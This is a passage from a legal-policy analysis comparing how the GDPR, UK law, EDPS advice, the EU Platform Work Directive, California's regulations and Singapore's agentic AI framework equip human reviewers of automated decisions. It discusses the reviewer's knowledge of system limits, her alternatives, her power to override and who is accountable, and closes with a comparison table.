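Agreement rates would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that approval rates are. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

Regulators therefore seem able to enforce the duty as a requirement to design against automation bias and test for it, but not as a requirement that each reviewer be in a particular state of mind. If they accept a one-line warning as proof of compliance, the duty will probably achieve little.

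### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions and was at issue in the SCHUFA judgment, protects the people affected by those decisions and helps reviewers only indirectly. Where a contract or a person's explicit consent permits such a decision, the organisation must at least let that person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The AI Act leaves these rights in place.

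An organisation can avoid the EU's restriction on fully automated decisions by having a person make the decision. This gives it a reason to add a reviewer, but not necessarily to inform her. EU data protection authorities have therefore said in guidance that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

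"All the relevant data" would include the two dates of birth, but it's less clear that it includes the option to request a payslip, which is a fact about the office's procedures. So here too the reviewer needs the power to refuse, but nobody has to tell her about a third option. The office still takes a legal risk if it tells her too little, because a court might decide that she contributed nothing and that the decision was therefore automated.

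The GDPR is clearer about accountability. The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to show that it does. For the benefits agent, that organisation is normally the office, not the caseworker. But the GDPR doesn't require the office to tell the caseworker this, and it doesn't stop her manager from disciplining her for a mistake.

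The UK now has its own wording in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. ICO guidance on AI published before the Act describes reviewers who take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. A caseworker given only two buttons, such as approve and reject, could fit this description without ever learning that a third response was possible.

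### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The EDPS paper comes closer to answering all four questions, but it isn't law and expressly offers no legal interpretation. It recommends that reviewers' training cover at least how the system works, its limits, examples of its failures, the actions reviewers are expected to take, the tools for regaining control, and the purpose of their work. It also recommends that, where a decision requires discretion, reviewers get criteria for judging whether it is good.

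The EDPS recommends explaining the actions and tools within the system, so a caseworker with this training would know which responses she could select but might not know which ones the office had removed. The advice would cover a "Request payslip" button, but it is unclear whether it would cover the office's option to request a payslip by letter.

The EDPS gives more attention to whether reviewers can use their power to override the system, which in its view they can do only if they don't fear consequences from their organisation. It reports that at some of the Polish job centres described earlier, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Under the AI Act, software that allowed overrides might satisfy Article 14, but an office whose managers prohibited them would not give its staff the authority that Article 26 requires.

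The paper also warns against making reviewers scapegoats. If a reviewer misses an alert, it recommends investigating why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures were adequate. It calls for clearly defined responsibilities, but its list of training topics doesn't include who is accountable for the outcome, so a caseworker could be trained on every topic and still not know whether she is accountable.

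The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes that when reviewers rely heavily on an AI system's recommendations, organisations presume the process is automated and apply effective oversight accordingly. This would stop organisations from treating a reviewer's approval alone as sufficient protection. It is also simpler than proving what influenced each decision, though the EDPS doesn't say how much reliance should trigger the presumption.

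The EDPS says that reviewers might have to explain their decision when they reject an output, but doesn't suggest the same for approvals. Such explanations can help a developer correct the system, but requiring them only for rejections gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve, which could work against the EDPS's other suggestions. An office could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases, or for reasons in a random sample of files.

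One of the paper's examples, Australia's Robodebt system, closely resembles the benefits office. Between 2016 and 2019, the system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Telling staff they could override the notices would not have given them more time or changed their targets.

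Research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also suggests that an organisation's priorities affect its reviewers. According to the EDPS, the study included experiments with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A law that gives reviewers authority may therefore do little for applicants if reviewers use it to pursue the company's goals.

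### Employment, platform work and agents

The EU's Platform Work Directive, unlike the AI Act, protects staff who oversee automated decisions from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The directive covers digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign deliveries to couriers through an app. These companies must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

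EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It would protect a platform's employee who refuses to suspend a courier's account, but not a caseworker who refuses to suspend a benefit, although both have reason to fear blame. It doesn't require the platform to tell its employee about options other than suspending the account or refusing to, such as asking the courier for an explanation first.

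California takes a different approach in its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology. These apply to certain businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, for example about jobs, housing or loans. A business that already uses it must comply by 1 January 2027, which includes notifying people and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. The rules don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must:

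- know how to interpret and use the system's output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This gives businesses a reason to train their reviewers, because having someone merely click "Approve" doesn't exempt them. "Any other information" is also broader than the system's output. If a recruiter could ask an applicant about a gap in employment, the answer might be relevant. But the regulations don't expressly require the business to tell the recruiter that asking is an option, or who will be held responsible for a wrongful rejection.

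On 30 September 2026, California also adopted a law on firing by AI alone. Requiring a person to take part in a dismissal is a sensible minimum, but how much it protects the employee depends on whether the manager sees the evidence and knows of alternatives, such as a warning or a transfer.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It recommends making people meaningfully accountable for agents and defining significant checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. It addresses accountability more directly than Article 14 does. But an organisation can name an accountable person and choose sensible checkpoints, and still give that person a badly designed approval request.

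### The rules compared

None of the binding rules below expressly requires anyone to tell the reviewer about a third option. "Power only" means the rule requires the reviewer to be able to refuse or change the system's decision, but doesn't separately require anyone to tell her she can.

| Rule or guidance | System's limits | Available alternatives | Power to override | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
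| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, but the information goes to the deployer | No | Oversight measures, described to the deployer | Only the provider's name and contact details |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Yes, she must be able to understand them | No | Power only, including a way to stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Indirectly, through training | No | Power only, as "authority" | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Power only, implied by human intervention | No |
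| UK data protection law | No | No | Power only, implied by meaningful involvement | No |
| EDPS paper (advice) | Yes, in training | Partly: actions and tools within the system | Yes, in training | Partly: clear responsibilities, but not a training topic |
| Platform Work Directive | Indirectly, through training | No | Power only, with protection from retaliation | No |
| California's privacy regulations, if a business relies on human involvement | Partly: she must know how to interpret the output | No | Power only | No |
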